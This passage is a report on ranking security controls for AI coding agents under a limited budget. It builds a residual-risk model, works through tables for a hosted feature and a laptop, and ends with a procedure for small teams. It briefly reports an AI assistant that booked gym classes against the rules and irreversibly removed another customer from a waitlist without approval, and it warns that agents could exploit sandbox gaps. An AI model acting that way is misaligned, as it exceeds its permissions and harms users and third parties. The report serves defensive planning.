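The three mandatory controls together block simple attacks that NVIDIA has seen in practice. The recommended ones deal with harder attacks, such as kernel exploits, and make the machine more difficult to explore. A rule about configuration files therefore ranks above a separate kernel, which takes much more work to set up.

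The list covers only one threat, prompt injection hidden in material that a coding agent reads. None of the nine controls caps processor time, memory or spending. A company with a hosted feature also has to deal with hostile customers and runaway programs, so it can't adopt the list unchanged.

Human approval comes last in NVIDIA's scheme. Company policy first bans access to the most critical files, and users cannot override the ban. Next, the agent can work freely in its workspace, except on configuration files. It can then be given specific exceptions, such as permission to read one SSH key. The harness blocks everything else unless the user approves the individual case, which should happen rarely. NVIDIA considers blocking specific commands redundant once the operating system enforces these limits, though it can serve as a backup if the sandbox is misconfigured.

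*LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists four layers in a different order. The first is a sandbox that also blocks outbound connections and limits processor use, memory and running time (for example, to 30 seconds). The second is scanners and model reviewers. The third is human approval for code that changes data, calls outside services or could destroy something. The fourth is a trusted program that handles logins and permissions so that the model never does. Rempe gives no reason for the order, and the first layer contains three of the four main controls, so the list is little help to a team that can't afford all of it.

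Government guidance is broader still. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which makes over 100 recommendations without ranking them. It does, however, put containment and the ability to undo damage ahead of efficiency. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. It also recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as system resets, outbound connections and the deletion of critical records.

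The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. Agents should always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible. The NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no outside network. A similar scale for isolation runs from sharing a machine with other work to dedicated hardware. A team can use these scales to find the next step for each control, but not to decide which of the two steps to take first.

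The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a separate statement that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough, which is a reason to pay for prevention before extra monitoring. (The statement is on the NCSC's own news page.)

The sources differ most over how much to rely on human oversight. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, summarises an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. ICAEW takes the report to mean that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers as agents become more capable. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. NVIDIA's approach, which reserves human review for a few unusual requests, fits the evidence better.

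None of these lists shows both how much a control helps and how long it takes to implement. A team needs both to decide how to spend a fixed number of days.

### A model of residual risk

The calculation starts with the harm a team would expect in a year without any controls. The table shows one way to estimate this for the hosted data-analysis feature. Its figures and all other inputs to this section's calculations are illustrative.

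| Vulnerability class | How often | Loss each time | Expected loss a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host compromise | Once in 20 years | $80,000 | $4,000 | 40 |
| Exfiltration | Once in 10 years | $30,000 | $3,000 | 30 |
| Resource exhaustion | 15 times a year | $100 | $1,500 | 15 |
| Harmful authorised action | Once in 2 years | $3,000 | $1,500 | 15 |

The weights divide the total expected loss of $10,000 into 100 points, so each point is worth $100 a year. The team then estimates how many working days each control takes and what share of the harm in each class it stops.

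| Control | Days | Host compromise | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion | Harmful authorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Egress restriction | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource limits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Human confirmation | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Code check | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

No share is 1, because any boundary can fail.

If a control stops a share *e* of a class, it lets through 1 − *e*. With several controls, the model multiplies what each lets through. Residual risk is the total over all four classes:

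Residual risk = Σᵥ wᵥ × Πᵢ (1 − eᵢᵥ)

Here wᵥ is the weight of class *v*, and eᵢᵥ is the share of that class that control *i* stops. The product covers only the controls the team has chosen. For example, a sandbox and egress restriction together reduce host compromise from 40 points to 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4.

Each of the five controls is either included or left out, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A spreadsheet can calculate the residual risk and cost of each combination, and the team picks the affordable one with the lowest residual risk.

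### Nine days for the hosted feature

The team has nine days, which is enough for 16 of the 32 combinations. The best is resource limits, egress restriction and a sandbox, which uses all nine days and removes 72.3 of the 100 points. The next best omits the resource limits and removes 58.8.

The greedy rule often gives the same answer with less arithmetic. From the controls that fit the remaining budget, the team picks the one that removes the most risk per day, then recalculates the others and repeats until nothing else fits. The table shows how many risk points each control would remove per day at each step.

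| Step | Resource limits | Egress restriction | Sandbox | Code check | Human confirmation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 | Resource limits |
| 2 | Bought | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 | Egress restriction |
| 3 | Bought | Bought | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | Sandbox |

The recalculation matters because a control adds less value once the team has others that do similar work. The code check would remove 22.5 points on its own but only 4.7 after the first three purchases, because the sandbox and the egress filter already stop most of what it would catch.

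The value of confirmation falls less, from 21.5 points to 9.7 once the first three controls are in place. Of those 9.7 points, 7.5 come from harmful authorised actions, which none of the first three controls affects. The code check ranks just ahead of confirmation when each control is valued separately, but after the first three controls, confirmation removes twice as much as the code check and is better value per day.

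The greedy rule can go wrong when a quick control, chosen early, leaves too few days for a more useful one. The table compares the rule's selection with the best combination at several budgets.

| Budget in days | Best combination | Points removed | Points removed by the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Egress | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Egress, limits | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 6 | Sandbox, limits | 51.5 | 45.5 |
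| 8 | Sandbox, egress | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| 9 | Sandbox, egress, limits | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| 13 | The same, plus the code check | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 15 | Sandbox, egress, limits, confirmation | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| 19 | All five | 85.4 | 85.4 |

At three days, the rule buys the limits first and then can't afford anything else. Trying every combination avoids this mistake.

The first nine days of work remove 72.3 points and the next ten remove only 13.1, so a team may do better to stop early. If a working day costs $500, each of the first three controls pays for itself within a year. For example, the sandbox costs $2,500 and saves another $2,680 a year once the limits and egress restriction are in place. After those three, confirmation would take about three years to pay for itself, and the code check more than four.

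More than half of the 27.7 points that remain after nine days of work come from harmful authorised actions. Narrowing the feature's permissions may reduce that risk with less work than either remaining control. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Suppose switching the feature to the read-only database account described earlier takes half a day and stops 90% of harmful authorised actions. The total removed would rise to 85.8 points after nine and a half days, slightly more than all five controls remove in 19 days.

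### A close call on the laptop

A developer with a coding agent has no hostile customers, but the laptop holds valuable credentials, and the agent can change the developer's work and accounts. Suppose the risk weights are 25 for host compromise, 35 for exfiltration, 5 for resource exhaustion and 35 for harmful authorised action.

An Australian case shows why the last weight is high. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the removal. An egress filter that allowed the booking site would not have prevented this.

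With the same days and shares as before, the best combinations for nine days are almost level:

| Combination | Days | Points removed | What mostly remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress restriction and confirmation | 9 | 55.9 | Harmful authorised action (17.5), host compromise (16) |
| Egress restriction, limits and sandbox | 9 | 54.9 | Harmful authorised action (35) |

The greedy rule picks the second combination. It selects egress restriction first, then the limits, because the limits remove 4.5 points in a day. The remaining five days are too few for confirmation, which takes six. With a tenth day, the rule would select all three controls, which together remove 60.4 points.

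A one-point lead means little when the inputs are guesses. Both combinations stop 84% of exfiltration, so the choice depends on the other three classes. If the weight for harmful authorised action were 33 instead of 35, with the others unchanged, the two would tie. If confirmation stopped 40% of these actions instead of 50%, the first combination would remove only 52.4 points and fall behind the second. To stay ahead, it needs confirmation to stop at least 47%, well above the 17% of dangerous commands that testers refused even early in a session.

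Tools that take less time to set up can change the choice of controls more than better estimates would. The five days for a sandbox include setting up strong isolation, but some process sandboxes already come with file rules and an egress filter. Suppose a developer can set up such a tool in two days, and its file rules stop 0.6 of host compromise instead of 0.8, while its egress filter works as well as before. The developer can then add limits and confirmation within the same nine days and remove 71.1 points. Even if confirmation stops only 0.17 of harmful authorised actions, this combination removes 59.6 points, more than either of the original two combinations.

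A separate kernel that restored the 0.8 share would add only 3.2 points. This is consistent with NVIDIA's decision to require egress and file rules but merely recommend virtualisation. For the hosted feature, where a hostile customer might attack the kernel, a team should assume that simple file rules stop a smaller share.

### Controls that overlap or depend on each other

The formula assumes that controls work independently, meaning that a control which stops 20% of all attempts at host compromise also stops 20% of those that get past the sandbox.

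Suppose the sandbox stops 80 of 100 attempts and the egress filter alone would stop 20. If the two controls work independently, the filter stops 4 of the 20 that the sandbox misses, and 16 get through. If the filter stops only attempts that the sandbox also stops, it adds nothing and 20 get through. If it stops exactly the 20 that the sandbox misses, none get through.

If these two extremes are applied to every class, the three controls chosen for the hosted feature would remove between 69.5 and 83.5 points, and they remain the best choice on a nine-day budget in both cases. On the laptop, the sandbox combination wins by two points at each extreme, so egress restriction and confirmation keep their narrow lead only under assumptions between the two.

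Some controls also depend on another control to work. On a laptop without a sandbox, generated code may be able to switch off the egress filter or go around it. If egress restriction does nothing without a sandbox, then combining it with confirmation removes only the 29.5 points that confirmation removes alone. The sandbox combination still removes 54.9 points, so it is the better choice.

Controls can fail together too. For example, code that changes a hook can escape the file rules and the network rules at once. If there is a one-in-ten chance that such a gap makes both the sandbox and the egress filter useless on the hosted feature, the chosen controls would remove an expected 66.4 points instead of 72.3. Protecting configuration files closes this gap and uses little of the budget, so a team should treat it as part of the sandbox and do it first.

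The removal experiments described earlier showed similar dependence, so the shares in the model shouldn't come from tests of single controls alone.

### Guesses, attackers and habits

A total score can look precise even when its inputs are poor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov avoided giving sandbox products a total score, but a team on a limited budget has to choose weights. It can at least set its own weights and check how wrong they could be.

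The hosted ranking passes this check. With the other weights unchanged, the weight for harmful authorised action would have to rise from 15 to more than 65 before another combination ranked first. The sandbox's share of host compromise could fall from 0.8 to about 0.36 without changing the result. A team can justify these three controls without accurate figures, as long as it is confident that the true values are within those limits.

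The shares fall when attackers can retry. If a hostile customer makes three independent attempts at each attack and needs only one to succeed, the controls have to stop all three. The hosted combination stops 84% of single attempts at host compromise and at exfiltration, but only 0.84³, or about 59%, of three-attempt attacks. The total removed falls from 72.3 to 55.0 points.

Retries hurt weak controls more, which strengthens the case for the sandbox. Replacing the sandbox with the code check would remove 58.1 points against single attempts but only 36.5 against three. On the laptop, the sandbox combination leads 40.1 points to 39.4 against three attempts.

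Real attack attempts aren't independent, because a sound boundary stops the same attack every time and an attacker who finds a gap can keep using it. Turner reports an NCSC warning that agents could find and exploit such gaps themselves. The NCSC advises organisations to use several layers of isolation and check their settings regularly. A team that expects persistent attackers should enter the share of attacks a control would still stop after many attempts, which may be close to zero for a text filter.

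Attackers can also adapt to the controls. Once an egress filter blocks uploads, a hostile customer may ask for code that prints a password in the reply. The formula keeps each class's weight fixed, so it can't predict that shift. After each purchase, the team should look at the largest remaining class and consider what an attacker would try next.

People also weaken controls. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, notes that many developers let their coding agents act without approval. Anthropic found that users skipped all permission checks in a quarter of interactive sessions. If users did the same on the laptop, confirmation would stop 0.375 of harmful authorised actions instead of 0.5, and the shares of host compromise and exfiltration it stops would each fall from 0.2 to 0.15. Confirmation combined with egress restriction would then remove 50.2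 points, well behind the sandbox combination.

Zhang and colleagues' survey of OpenClaw settings suggests that a sandbox users have to switch on still depends on their habits. Controls that are on by default and that ordinary users can't disable deserve a larger share of the budget.

Confirmation also takes developers' time after set-up, which a set-up estimate can miss. Answering the 13 questions a day suggested earlier takes each developer about 16 hours a year, or two working days. If the six days cover only the set-up, the first-year total for one developer is eight days, and egress restriction and confirmation together no longer fit the budget.

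### A procedure for a small team

A small team can probably do the whole exercise in an afternoon:

1. Remove any permission or task the product can do without. A read-only account or a dropped feature may cost less than any of the controls.
2. Write down the most likely harm in each of the four classes, how often it might happen and what it would cost. Scale the totals to 100 points.
3. Estimate the days each control would take, including its upkeep in the first year. Count patches, allowlist changes, confirmation questions and false alarms.
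4. Give each share a low, a likely and a high value. Use tests of the team's own product where possible, and keep the range wide if a test was inconclusive.
5. Mark any control that needs another one. If the egress filter needs a sandbox, set its shares to zero in every combination without one.
6. Calculate all 32 combinations in a spreadsheet and remove those that exceed the budget.
7. Repeat the calculation with the low and high values, and with different weights. If the same combination keeps winning, choose it. If two swap places, treat them as tied and start with the controls they share.
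8. Choose between tied combinations by asking which is easier to test and harder for users to switch off.
9. Install the control with the highest value per day first, as long as it doesn't depend on another. Test it with a harmless violation, such as a connection to an unlisted site, before starting the next.
10. Recalculate when the agent gains a new permission, after an incident, and at least twice a year.

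The team also needs a way to stop everything at once, which the NCSC recommends for any autonomous agent. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the emergency stop should also cut its network access and its connection to the model. For the hosted feature, this could be one script that stops the containers and revokes their credentials. The team should test the script before the feature goes live.
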